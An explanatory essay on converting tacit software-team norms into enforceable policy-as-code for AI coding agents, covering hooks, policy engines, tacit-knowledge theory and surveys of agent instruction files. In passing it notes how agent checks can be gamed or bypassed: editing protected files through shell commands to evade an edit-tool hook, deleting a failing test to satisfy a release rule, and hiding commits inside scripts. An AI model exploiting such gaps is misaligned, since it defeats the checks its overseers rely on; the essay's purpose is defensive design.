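# Turning tacit engineering norms into machine-checkable rules for AI agents

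## Engineering norms, AI agents and policy-as-code

An engineering norm is a shared expectation about how a team does its technical work, such as when to release software, who must review a change first, and which files to leave alone. Some norms are written in a handbook. Many are tacit, meaning people follow them and correct each other for breaking them without ever having stated them. This works tolerably well while everyone who changes the software belongs to the team. Teams now give part of the work to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like edit files, run commands or release software. Agents do not pick up norms by working alongside people, so organisations write the norms down and have software enforce some of them. Policy-as-code, the practice of keeping an organisation's rules as versioned, tested files that software evaluates, is older than these agents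 and provides most of the tooling for this.

### Norms in everyday engineering work

GitLab, which makes a software development platform, stops changing its production systems (the live ones customers use) around the turn of the year. Its *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025) ran from 22 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. According to an earlier GitLab notice, *Production Change Lock updates*, the company does this to reduce risk when far fewer staff are available.

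Miami University's *Best Practice* requires every merge request (a proposal to change shared code) to be approved by one person who neither wrote it nor contributed to it. In *Introduction to Sentinel*, HashiCorp co-founder Armon Dadgar gives an example from operations, where teams run at least two copies of any service so that one survives if the other fails. No regulation requires this; teams learn it over time. Most projects also have files that everyone leaves alone, such as the settings file that holds the passwords. Some written rules still call for judgement. *Software Engineering at Google* (O'Reilly) gives the example that programmers at Google must choose names that are "as descriptive as possible, within reason".

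One norm, of a kind that many software teams hold, will serve as the example throughout:

> No production release without passing tests and the release manager's approval, except in an emergency.

An experienced colleague can follow this sentence because she knows things it doesn't state. She knows which tests count, which one regularly fails for no good reason, and who stands in for the release manager in August. She also knows that a broken checkout page is an emergency and an impatient customer is not.

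### How a change reaches production

Long before AI agents arrived, organisations controlled changes to their systems through change management, a process carried out largely by people. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the steps in its catalogue of security controls, in an entry that CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces: decide which kinds of change need control, review each proposal and approve or reject it, document the decision, carry out the approved changes and keep the records.

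The process usually starts with a change ticket, a record of what someone wants to change and how. GitLab's *Change Management* sorts tickets into four levels of criticality, C1 to C4, with a template for each. For the two most critical levels, GitLab's *Platform Leadership Review Guidelines* restrict approval to engineering managers and senior engineers, and call for a reviewer from outside the author's team.

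In peer review, a colleague reads a change and then comments on it or approves it. A change advisory board is a committee, typically from outside the team, that judges proposed changes. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, favours peer review backed by automated checks. Both peer review and boards can satisfy segregation of duties, which requires that the person who makes a change is not the one who approves it. According to DORA, the purpose is to prevent any individual from controlling the process from end to end.

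Software tests the change alongside the people. A developer submits work as a commit to version control, the system that stores every version of the code. Continuous Delivery's *Patterns* describes a process called a deployment pipeline, in which each commit triggers software that builds an installable package and runs quick automated tests, all within a few minutes. If the tests pass, a longer set runs. Versions that pass everything can then be deployed on demand to performance testing, to staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and to production. The pipeline grew out of projects at the consultancy ThoughtWorks, where the first deployment to production had taken an entire weekend. In 2005, the team on the original project cut deployment time to less than an hour.

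*The Deployment Pipeline* (2010) describes the chain as a series of gates, each of which raises confidence in the version up for release. A gate is an enforced check that an action must pass before it takes effect. An approval gate opens only when an authorised person has approved that particular change.

So machines enforced part of the example norm well before AI agents did. A pipeline can stop a release whose tests fail, whether or not the developer knows the norm. Approval and emergencies have depended much more on tickets, chat and good sense, and even GitLab's detailed handbook relies on these. Its guidance on whether a small update to server configuration needs the full process is "Use your judgement". Staff who are still unsure should ask in a chat channel, or open a ticket and err on the side of caution.

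### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request for the harness to perform one action. If it responds with a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

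Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a shop's checkout page and release the fix. The model requests the contents of a file, and the harness reads the file and returns the text. The model then requests an edit and a test run. When the tests pass, it requests the command that releases the new version. The model never acts on the machine directly. It submits each action as a structured request, which another program can check and refuse before it is executed.

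Agents already do much of what change management reserved for people. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The agents answered review comments and often merged their own work. Human review was optional, so software could write, review and merge a change without a person involved. This is a vendor's account of its own tool, and Lopopolo cautions that the results depend on heavy investment in that one codebase.

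### What a new colleague learns by watching

People absorb norms by doing the work. An engineer writing new functions is also "implicitly absorbing the context of the code base", as Greg Foster of the software company Graphite puts it in Stack Overflow's *Building shared coding guidelines for AI (and people too)*. An agent has only its training, its prompt and whatever it can open with its tools. On Lopopolo's team, Codex could not access knowledge in chat threads or people's heads, so a design decision settled in a chat was as unavailable to it as to someone hired three months later.

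An agent is, if anything, worse placed than a new hire to learn tacit norms, because a new hire can ask colleagues questions and notice their disapproval. Stack Overflow warns that briefing an agent differs from onboarding a junior developer, because a team cannot hand over a few documents and leave the agent to explore. An agent can also lose stated norms during a long session. When a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic acknowledges that this can lose important details.

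Models have learned a lot about how engineers usually behave from code and documentation, which helps them follow general norms but can lead them to break local ones. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* explains that some of the company's rules differ fundamentally from outside practice. For example, Google's C++ programmers are not allowed to use exceptions, a standard feature of the language for handling errors. A model that writes good conventional C++ would break that rule because it had learned the convention.

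The easiest remedy is an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads as guidance when it starts work. Its contents become part of the prompt, so they inform what the model requests next, but they cannot stop a request from being carried out. To do that, organisations have turned to policy-as-code, which they first built to control what people do.

### Where policy-as-code came from

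Infrastructure-as-code means describing servers and networks in text files, which a program then uses to build them. According to Dadgar, it gave operations teams a history of who changed what and why, and let them repeat a set-up a thousand times. An organisation could trust a handful of experts with such power, but once many more people had it, including some who knew little about infrastructure, one of them could accidentally open the company's network to the whole internet. Security and compliance teams responded with Word documents and checklists. Reviewers checked each change against the list by hand, and developers waited days or weeks for an answer.

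Policy-as-code gives the checklist the same treatment as the servers. The rules go into text files under version control, the authors test them like other code, and a program applies them. HashiCorp's *Policy as Code* adds that comments in the file can record why a policy exists, so that people need not rely on "oral tradition" for the reasons. (They can, if somebody writes the comments.)

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, a program that takes a proposed action and a set of rules and returns a decision. Despite its name, it is not an AI agent. It was first released in July 2016, according to the *OPA sandbox proposal* to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects. HashiCorp announced a commercial counterpart, Sentinel, in mid-2017. Goldman Sachs and Netflix were among the companies running OPA in production by the time of CNCF's *Cloud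 Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021). According to InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026), HashiCorp now prefers tfpolicy, a newer framework in public beta, and is introducing an AI agent that drafts and tests the policies.

### The basic parts

A policy-as-code system needs a place to intercept actions, a program that decides whether to allow them, a rule file and a log. The separation of deciding from enforcing predates all the products above. IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1999), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, distinguished a "policy decision point" from a "policy enforcement point". The second part of Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* illustrates the division with a gateway that receives outside requests. The gateway queries the policy engine about each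 request, then forwards or rejects it based on the engine's decision. The rules are kept outside the gateway's code, so their owners can change them without rebuilding the gateway.

The obvious place to intercept an agent's action is between the tool call and its execution. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes a policy engine there that evaluates each request before it runs and can log every decision to allow or deny, with a timestamp.

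A hook does the same job on a small scale. It is a script that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before a tool call, and that can stop the action. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code includes one for the files nobody touches:

1. The model requests an edit, and the harness passes the script a record with the name of the tool and the path of the file.
2. The script compares the path with a list of protected patterns.
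3. If it finds a match, it ends with exit code 2. The harness cancels the edit and returns the script's explanation to the model, which can then try something else.
4. If it finds none, it ends with exit code 0, which means "no objection". The harness then applies its ordinary permission checks.

A second hook can write every command to a log file, and it does so even when another hook blocks the command.

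Such a script can include a list of file names, but other rules need facts from elsewhere. One policy in the OPA proposal lets employees see their own salary and the salaries of the people who report to them. To apply the second part, the engine needs a table of who manages whom. Similarly, a program cannot check for "the release manager's approval" without a current list of release managers and a trustworthy record of what they approved.

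### From habit to enforced rule

Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* describes how policies tend to develop. They start as tribal knowledge, which people have to ask about. People tire of answering, so they write the policy on a wiki, where it goes out of date. Growth, automation or frequent violations then lead them to build it into their software, where only people who read code can find it, and eventually they move it to a policy engine. Lopopolo's team followed a similar route with its agents. It turned review comments into documentation, and where documentation fell short, it would "promote the rule into code".

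Part of an engineering norm can be lost when the habit is written down, when that statement is turned into a checkable rule, or when the rule is enforced.

Engineers who share the habit of a holiday freeze know that it has to do with thin staffing, so they would also hesitate to make changes in a week when half the team is away at a conference. A written rule that gives only the dates in December and January omits the reason, so it doesn't cover the conference week.

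A rule, in the strict sense, is a norm stated precisely enough for a program to decide whether an action or file satisfies it. CNCF observes that engines such as OPA excel at clear yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on publicly accessible storage, and that AI-generated changes often blur the lines. To make "emergency" checkable, someone has to replace it with a fact that a program can look up, such as an open incident ticket of the highest severity. But the ticket may not coincide with the actual emergency. If the checkout page goes down and nobody has opened a ticket yet, an agent with the repair ready meets a false block, which is a refusal of an action that the norm, properly understood, allows. If the ticket stays open for two days after the repair, an untested release can go out under the emergency exception, which is a missed violation, an action that breaks the norm and is let through.

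Enforcement covers only the actions that someone thought to check. The hook for protected files runs when Claude Code uses its editing tools, but Anthropic points out that Claude can also change files by running shell commands, which do not trigger a hook on the editing tools. An agent could therefore rewrite the password file from the command line without triggering the check, even if the file is on the protected list.

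## Putting tacit norms into words

Someone who writes a hook for protected files already knows which files to list. Many norms have no such list because nobody has put them into words. Whether anybody could depends largely on why they have gone unsaid, a question philosophers and sociologists were asking long before software teams were.

### Why some knowledge stays unsaid

Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements but cannot say what they are, and may even be completely wrong about how she does it. She attends to the ride as a whole, not to the movements she relies on. For Polanyi, knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot specify the particulars they rely on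 in this way.

Similarly, we can recognize a friend at a glance, yet almost any description we could give of her would fit millions of other people. People pass on such skills mainly through practice. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes Polanyi as writing that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up even rules that the master does not explicitly know.

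Experienced code reviewers seem to work partly like this. In *Encoding Team Standards*, ThoughtWorks engineer Garg (2026) describes a senior engineer who sees almost instantly, without a checklist, that a change handles errors incompletely or breaks the team's naming conventions. Unlike the cyclist, Garg's engineer can explain her judgment if asked.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit,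 but he sees no way at present to do so for collective knowledge. In one of his examples, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

A newcomer cannot easily tell which kind of tacit knowledge she is missing, because she has to learn every kind by spending time with people who already have it. The kinds also usually occur together, so the table below gives only the main kind for each of five engineering norms. The sorting is open to argument, since Collins was not writing about software teams.

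| Norm | Main kind | What the team can write down |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the settings file that holds the passwords | Relational | All of it: the file's location |
| One test fails at random, so its failure does not stop a release | Relational | The name of the test, for as long as it stays unreliable |
| Stop a release when the graphs look wrong | Somatic | Part of it, as limits on error rates and response times |
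| Names should be "as descriptive as possible, within reason" | Collective | Good and bad examples, but no definition |
| An emergency justifies skipping the approval | Collective | Clear cases on either side, but no complete boundary |

The norm about graphs fits least well, because an operator who sees from the shape of a line that a release is going badly is using trained perception, much as we do with faces, and hardly any bodily skill in the ordinary sense. A program that measures error rates can still reproduce some of what she does. The norm about emergencies is different, because what counts as one depends on what the company and its customers currently tolerate, which no single engineer knows.

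### Can a team's judgement be made explicit?

Many people who write instructions for agents are optimistic about this. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) takes up the work of the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who held that companies gain an advantage by converting tacit knowledge into explicit, transferable form, and applies it to agents. Garg likewise thinks that the team already has the knowledge and lacks only a way to distribute it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

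1. The members of a team largely agree on what a norm requires in particular cases.
2. Their agreement depends on features of those cases, even if nobody can name the features.
3. Somebody can find these features by questioning people or studying their past decisions.
4. A reader who lacks the team's experience can correctly apply a statement of the features.

If all this is true, a text can reproduce the team's judgement. Agreement almost certainly depends on something in the cases, since otherwise it would be a coincidence, but the other claims are less certain.

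Teams agree less than they think. On one of Garg's projects, two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security concern "critical" rather than "important", and neither had noticed because they reviewed different changes. The team had no shared threshold to write down until the two had to settle on one in the interviews, so the written instruction was partly a new decision.

The builders of expert systems had trouble finding the features. These programs, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, used if-then rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Their builders interviewed the specialist, coded her answers, showed her where the program went wrong and tried again. This was so slow that people in the field spoke of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Specialists left out steps they no longer noticed, and the reasons they gave did not always match what they did. Polanyi's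 account predicts something like this, because he argues that studying the separate movements of a skill always leaves out the knack of coordinating them.

*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) describes a project that ran into the same difficulty when trying to give an AI agent the knowledge of simulation and visualisation specialists. The simulation expert insisted on checking that a calculation had converged (settled on a stable answer) before analysing it, which made a clear procedural rule. The visualisation expert's advice, such as drawing unconverged variables with dashed lines, depended on context and could not be reduced to simple rules, so the developers gave it to the language model as guidance. Expert systems could not use such advice, so the bottleneck is probably less severe today, but somebody still has to get the advice out of the expert.

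The last premise, that an outsider can apply the statement correctly, faces an older objection. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction with another, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too, so each rule for applying a rule seems to need a further rule.

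The emergency exception shows how quickly one definition requires another. Suppose the team defines an emergency as an outage that affects customers. For an agent to apply the rule, the team must also specify whether a very slow checkout page counts as an outage. If the team sets a limit of ten seconds, it must then specify whether the limit applies to the average load time or the slowest, and over what period.

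Wittgenstein's response is that people at some point stop interpreting and simply act as others do in a practice they have learned to share. Goodman's essay *The Tacit Dimension*, which shares its title with Polanyi's book, summarises the later Wittgenstein as holding that languages become meaningful within "forms of life". Collins also drew on that idea in his early work on the laser builders. Polanyi reaches a similar position by arguing that a statement is of no use to anyone who does not understand it, and that "all understanding is tacit".

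The regress establishes that no text is complete on its own, but readers can still interpret an incomplete text correctly, as programmers at Google evidently do with "within reason". How much a text has to contain depends on how much of the practice its reader already shares. A rule written for a language model can leave out general knowledge, such as what an outage is, but it has to include local knowledge, such as the fact that this team regards a slow checkout page as an outage in December but not in February. A policy engine has no background understanding at all, so a sentence that works well as guidance may still be impossible to check automatically.

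### What a partial statement can do

An incomplete statement of a norm can still be useful. Polanyi acknowledged that breaking a skill down into its movements can help in training. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he describes the rules of an art as maxims, which can guide someone able to combine them with practical knowledge but cannot replace that knowledge.

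Some experimental evidence supports him. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 20 constructed code changes three times each, once with no guidance, once with the original comments in which a human reviewer had raised the point, and once with an instruction distilled from those comments. Ten of the changes contained a problem that the model should report. It fully reported three of these problems without guidance, eight with the comments and all ten with the instruction.

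In one case, a one-sentence human comment asked a colleague to write out the word "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. When given that comment, the model flagged a parameter called "bk" and a shortened name for a phone number, neither of which the comment mentions. It flagged neither name when the comment was left out.

The model also applied the norms too broadly. In five further cases, an exception applied and the model should have left the code alone. It wrongly required a change in four of them when it had only the comments, and in two when it had the instruction, which stated the exception. With only five cases, drawn from five norms, the difference between comments and instructions could be due to chance. But it fits what one would expect, because a reviewer correcting a colleague states the norm and rarely lists its exceptions.

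### Asking senior engineers

The most direct way to collect norms is to interview the people who enforce them. Garg suggests questions like these:

- Which architectural decisions should never be left to individual judgement?
- Which conventions do people correct most often in AI-generated code?
- Which security checks do they apply by instinct?
- What makes them reject a change immediately?
- What separates a clean restructuring of code from an over-engineered one?

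The team turns each type of answer into a type of instruction. Architectural decisions become constraints on new code, frequent corrections become conventions to check, security instincts become a list of threats, and grounds for rejection become critical checks in review. The team then sorts the instructions by importance, for example into what code must do, should do and would ideally do. The text goes into the shared code repository, where anyone can propose a change and colleagues review it.

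For the release norm, an interviewer would ask the release manager which failed tests she has ignored in the past year, who approves releases when she is away, and which releases she let through without the usual steps. Asking about past cases works better than asking her to define "emergency", because she can remember what she did even if she cannot say what the cases had in common.

Garg reports that on his project, the first review a less experienced developer ran with the new instructions flagged a missing authorisation check, a kind of problem the team had previously caught only when a senior engineer happened to be reviewing. This is one practitioner's recollection, without measurements. He acknowledges that the interviews and upkeep take effort, and that overly prescriptive instructions can flag legitimate variations. He thinks a team of fifteen almost certainly needs this process,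 but a team of five may not.

Interviews depend on what people think to mention. Collins calls this difficulty "mismatched saliences", where the person with the knowledge does not realise what the other needs to hear. A release manager whose colleagues have always known about an unreliable test may never bring it up.

### Mining review comments

Old review comments record what people actually objected to, so they avoid some of the problems of memory. Asada and colleagues describe a system that turned such comments into instructions at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. (They call the results rules, but a language model has to interpret them.) It works as follows:

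1. The system collects comment threads from changes that the team has already merged. The researchers started with 3,579 threads from 19 repositories.
2. A language model discards threads that are too specific or of little value.
3. The system hides the human comment and has a model review the same change up to three times. If the model makes the same point in any attempt, the system drops the thread, on the theory that the model needs no reminder.
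4. A model drafts an instruction from each remaining thread and merges duplicates.
5. The system tests the draft on the original change and on an invented example. It makes the draft more specific if it fails on the original, and more general if it fails on the invented one.

The company deployed 544 of these instructions. Of the 464 that had a chance to be used during a 65-day study, the reviewing agent cited 259 at least once as the basis for a comment, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. It never cited the other 205. Nobody can tell from the logs whether these were useless, whether the agent failed to look them up, or whether the right situation never arose.

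The instructions also contained much that the reviewers had not written. The researchers traced 12 of them back to their sources and examined the 56 clauses that the agent had later given as reasons. Only two were explicit in the original comments. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no source for the other 16. In one thread, a reviewer had only suggested a maximum and minimum number of items in a list. The instruction added an explanation about costs that grow with each item, and two months later the agent used that explanation to criticise a notification inside a loop. The developer's copy of the code was then changed to address the criticism, so the addition may well have been sensible. But the model had added it, so a team that wants to record its own norms has to read the drafts and decide whether it agrees with them.

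The procedure counts a model as knowing a reviewer's point if it makes that point in one attempt out of three, although the model might miss it on the next real change. The tests check that an instruction produces a comment where it should, but not whether the agent also comments where it shouldn't. Comments on code are also a poor source for norms about timing, because people rarely write something like "not on a Friday" next to a line of code.

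### Turning mistakes into instructions

Other teams write down a norm only after something goes wrong. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft does this. When a reviewer catches an agent's mistake and the change's author accepts the comment, the author considers whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the author adds an instruction to a shared file, along with its scope, the reason for it and a reference to the original comment. Agents start every later session with the updated file.

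Of the team's first 18 general instructions, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the team's own analysis, and three from failures in production. The researchers tracked nine types of mistake and saw no repeats in "74 cumulative post-rule session-exposures". That figure adds up all the sessions that followed each new instruction, whether or not the occasion for the mistake came up, so it may overstate the number of chances to repeat one. The study covered 11 sessions over four weeks and had no comparison group, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the instructions caused the improvement.

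Instructions written one mistake at a time tend to be too broad. The Microsoft team told its agents to release every resource of a certain type after use, but later had to tell them never to release resources of that type that were network connections from a shared pool. The team noticed the contradiction in a code review and narrowed the first instruction. Software can help maintain instructions. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a system that decides whether a user's new correction repeats, refines or replaces an existing instruction. The system decided correctly in 15 of 16 cases, and in 13 of those it also identified the right existing instruction.

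Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further and automated many of the resulting checks. In its practice of "harness engineering", the team treats an agent's failure as a sign that something is missing from the agent's environment. The team first tried putting everything into one big AGENTS.md file, but this crowded out the task and soon became outdated. It replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that points to a structured folder of documents. Review comments, user-reported bugs and clean-up work all fed into these documents. The team moved some norms into code by having Codex write linters, which scan code for forbidden patterns. The linters' error messages include repair instructions, so an agent that breaks a norm immediately learns how to fix the problem.

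The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code. It now runs regular background tasks in which Codex looks for departures from a set of written principles and proposes repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The checks cover things like naming, file size, the format of log entries and which parts of the program may depend on which others, all of which are visible in the code and fairly easy to state. The team also started from an empty repository, so it had no long-standing habits to recover. Lopopolo is more cautious about harder norms. The agents are supposed to call in a human "only when judgment is required", and he writes that the team is still learning where human judgement helps most and how to encode it.

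Practitioners often report writing norms down after an AI makes a mistake, but such corrections may account for only a small share of changes to instruction files. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners who write instructions for AI coding tools. Of these, 78% gave correcting AI errors as a reason for changing the instructions, and 48% said they add instructions only when the AI makes a mistake. (Respondents could choose several answers to both questions.) The paper also examined the history of instruction files in 83 open-source projects. Of the 511 changes whose reasons the researchers could establish, only 6% were corrections, while more than half extended the guidance to new parts of a project or supplied background knowledge.

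Cai and colleagues suggest that people remember frustrating errors better than routine updates. That may be right, but developers do not always record that they are fixing an AI error, and fewer than 5% of the developers who received an invitation gave a usable answer. The 78% figure shows that correction is a familiar reason for changing instructions, but not that most written norms began as corrections. Some instructions in these files may never have been team norms, since 72% of respondents have an AI generate instructions and then refine them.

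### Norms that nobody has broken

A team that learns norms only from mistakes and review comments will miss those that nobody has broken yet. If nobody has ever released software while the finance department was running payroll, an agent may be the first to do so. Waiting for a mistake is acceptable when the result is a badly named variable, but not when it could disrupt payroll.

The survey by Cai and colleagues suggests a similar gap. Respondents rated system architecture the most important subject for instructions, yet it accounted for under 3% of the instructions in the projects. The researchers think that people write instructions in response to small, visible annoyances, while a system's overall design is harder to put into a short instruction.

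Agents are unlikely to ask about norms that nobody has written down. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that needed to know about a convention between parts of a program that neither the task description nor the code mentioned. Nothing the agent could observe suggested that it should ask, and it submitted, with full confidence, well-formed code that failed every test.

An agent can look for norms before it starts work. A post by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, recommends having the agent infer a developer's preferences from the repository and from past conversations, including earlier misunderstandings. This can recover conventions that nobody violates, because the existing code follows them. It works less well for things people avoid doing, because these leave little trace in a repository.

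Stack Overflow suggests an easier method: read each instruction in bad faith and rewrite it if it can be misinterpreted. For example, "no production release without passing tests" permits an agent to delete a failing test and release the software. No engineer on the team has ever done this, so no incident report or review comment forbids it, and a senior engineer would be unlikely to think of it in an interview. The team can add a rule against deleting failing tests, but it will then have to explain what to do with the tests for a feature it has removed on purpose.

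## When a norm can be checked by a machine

Before a team can turn a written norm into a rule, three conditions have to hold:

1. The relevant fact is observable. Some record that the program can read shows whether the agent complied.
2. Every term resolves to something concrete, such as a command, a file path, a number or a list of names.
3. The checker remembers enough history. If the norm depends on earlier events, the program has kept track of them.

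### Where the evidence is

Whether a program can observe a fact depends on what it inspects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, give the example of "run the linter". The instruction is clear, but an agent that runs the linter and finds nothing to fix leaves the same files as an agent that never ran it. A log of the agent's commands shows whether the linter ran.

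A program can also miss an action if it reads the wrong log. A harness records tool calls, so if an agent writes and runs a script that commits code, the harness may record only that a script ran. To catch the commit itself, a program has to watch the operating system, and *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system that does this.

Some facts leave no record. If the release manager approves a release by nodding across the desk, her approval isn't in any log. The team can fix this by changing the practice, for example by having her press a button instead.

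### What the words refer to

Before a program can check an instruction, somebody has to decide what the instruction rules out and where it applies. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), which presents a tool that converts instruction files into checks, discusses the instruction "Use pnpm". pnpm is one of several programs that install JavaScript packages. The instruction presumably rules out npm, a common alternative, but it leaves open whether it also rules out yarn and bun, and whether it covers the whole repository or only one folder. "Use pytest" raises a similar problem. Under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", it applies only to backend tests, but a program that reads the line on its own would apply it everywhere.

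### What the checker has to remember

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows what a program can enforce by watching a system step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far. One of the paper's examples forbids a system to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the system has read a file yet. It allows everything until the first read and blocks every message after that.

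"Run the full test suite before committing" needs a similar memory, but one that resets. A successful test run this morning proves little if the agent edited the code at noon, so Zheng and colleagues take the norm to require a successful run after the latest edit. A checker can handle this with two states:

- It starts in the state "untested".
- A successful run of the full suite changes the state to "tested".
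- Any edit to the source code changes it back to "untested".
- The checker allows a commit only in the state "tested".

A monitor can check only what has already happened, so it cannot enforce a promise with no deadline, such as "Every emergency release gets a review afterwards." However long the team waits, the review could still happen later. If the team adds a deadline of two days, a program can detect that the deadline has passed without a review and block the next ordinary release until someone does it.

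### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, explain the difference with a spill in a grocery store. A law that required the store to clean it up within three minutes would be a rule. The actual law requires reasonable care under the circumstances, which is a standard and takes judgement to apply.

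"Take reasonable care when changing the payment code" is also a standard. A machine could not check it even with a complete log of the agent's actions, because no set of commands or file paths is equivalent to "reasonable care".

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of legal rules and standards. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges their conduct. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

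Rules probably suit decisions that come up often and look much alike, since a software team has to work out the details only once. The case for rules is stronger with agents, because they can make hundreds of tool calls for one request and nobody can deliberate over each one. For a rare decision that is different every time, such as whether to release untested code during an outage, it may take less work to have a person apply a standard than to write a rule.

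Kaplow treats a norm's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule. "No releases on Fridays" and a two-page calendar of permitted release times are both rules. The short one is easier to write and apply, but it probably blocks more harmless releases and allows more risky ones.

### How many written norms qualify

Zheng and colleagues surveyed the instruction files of 64 popular public repositories to find out what enforcing them would take. They divided 84 files into 2,116 statements and counted a statement as a policy if it requires, forbids or sets conditions on an action by the agent. Policies made up 64% of the statements, and the rest described the project. The share ranged from zero in one repository to 97% in another. Policies accounted for 87% of statements about the development process but only 23% of those about architecture, which mostly describe folders and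 designs.

The researchers then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a checker would have to examine, placing each in the first category that fitted:

| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as a command or a network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
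| A sequence of events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Policies about sequences are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. They include release checklists and instructions to update the documentation whenever the software's behaviour changes. A hook that checks each command in isolation cannot enforce these policies.

The 1,127 policies in the last three rows are observable, meaning that files or system events contain the evidence. Only 26.4% of them stated every command, path and pattern that a checker would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, for example on whether the user had explicitly asked for something.

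The 26.4% that a team could turn into rules from the text alone comes to about 298 policies, or about 22% of all 1,361. Another 53% or so could become rules once someone supplied facts about the project, and about 8% would need facts about the task.

Policies about sequences of events, which require memory to check, were also the least complete. Only about 5% could be used as written, compared with 42% of policies about file contents. By subtraction, the figure for policies about single events is roughly 18%, so even a ban on one kind of command usually depends on local knowledge.

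The 53% is the most promising group. Someone can look up the test command once, and the resulting rule will work until the project changes. Facts about the task can differ between sessions, so a rule that depends on them needs a live source, such as a record of approvals.

The survey is a snapshot from 23 May 2026. Its sample skews towards AI-agent projects created after 2025, so a bank's or hospital's instructions could look quite different. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human annotators reviewed a sample of 100. Every statement counts equally, whether it concerns a naming preference or the deletion of customer data. The categories record where the evidence is, but a program may not be able to interpret that evidence. A ban on "messy" code, for example, concerns the contents of files, but no program can apply it until someone defines "messy". The 83% of policies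 that count as observable is therefore probably an upper limit on the share that code could check.

Other counts differ, partly because the researchers accepted different kinds of evidence. Voria and colleagues accepted only traces in the files that agents produce, and they classed at most 44% of 14,902 extracted instructions as explicit, actionable and observable.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether each rule extracted from formal policy documents had an objective pass-or-fail test, based on evidence such as logs, configuration or the state of a repository. The share of rules with such a test was 33.3% for selected articles of the EU's AI Act, 43.6% for NIST's AI risk framework, 75.0% for Microsoft's responsible AI standard and 85.7% for the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health information law. Because the range is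 so wide, a company should work out which of its own norms can be tested this way before assuming that any of these percentages apply to it.

### Six norms put to the test

The table below applies the three conditions to six norms. The first five come from the survey by Zheng and colleagues, and the sixth is common advice among programmers. An abstraction is general-purpose code that replaces several specific pieces. It is premature if someone writes it before knowing what the pieces have in common.

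| Norm | Where the evidence is | What someone must define | What the checker must remember | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never push to main directly" | Command log | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, as written |
| "Run the full test suite before committing" | Command log and record of edits | The test command | The last successful run and the last edit | Yes, with knowledge of the project |
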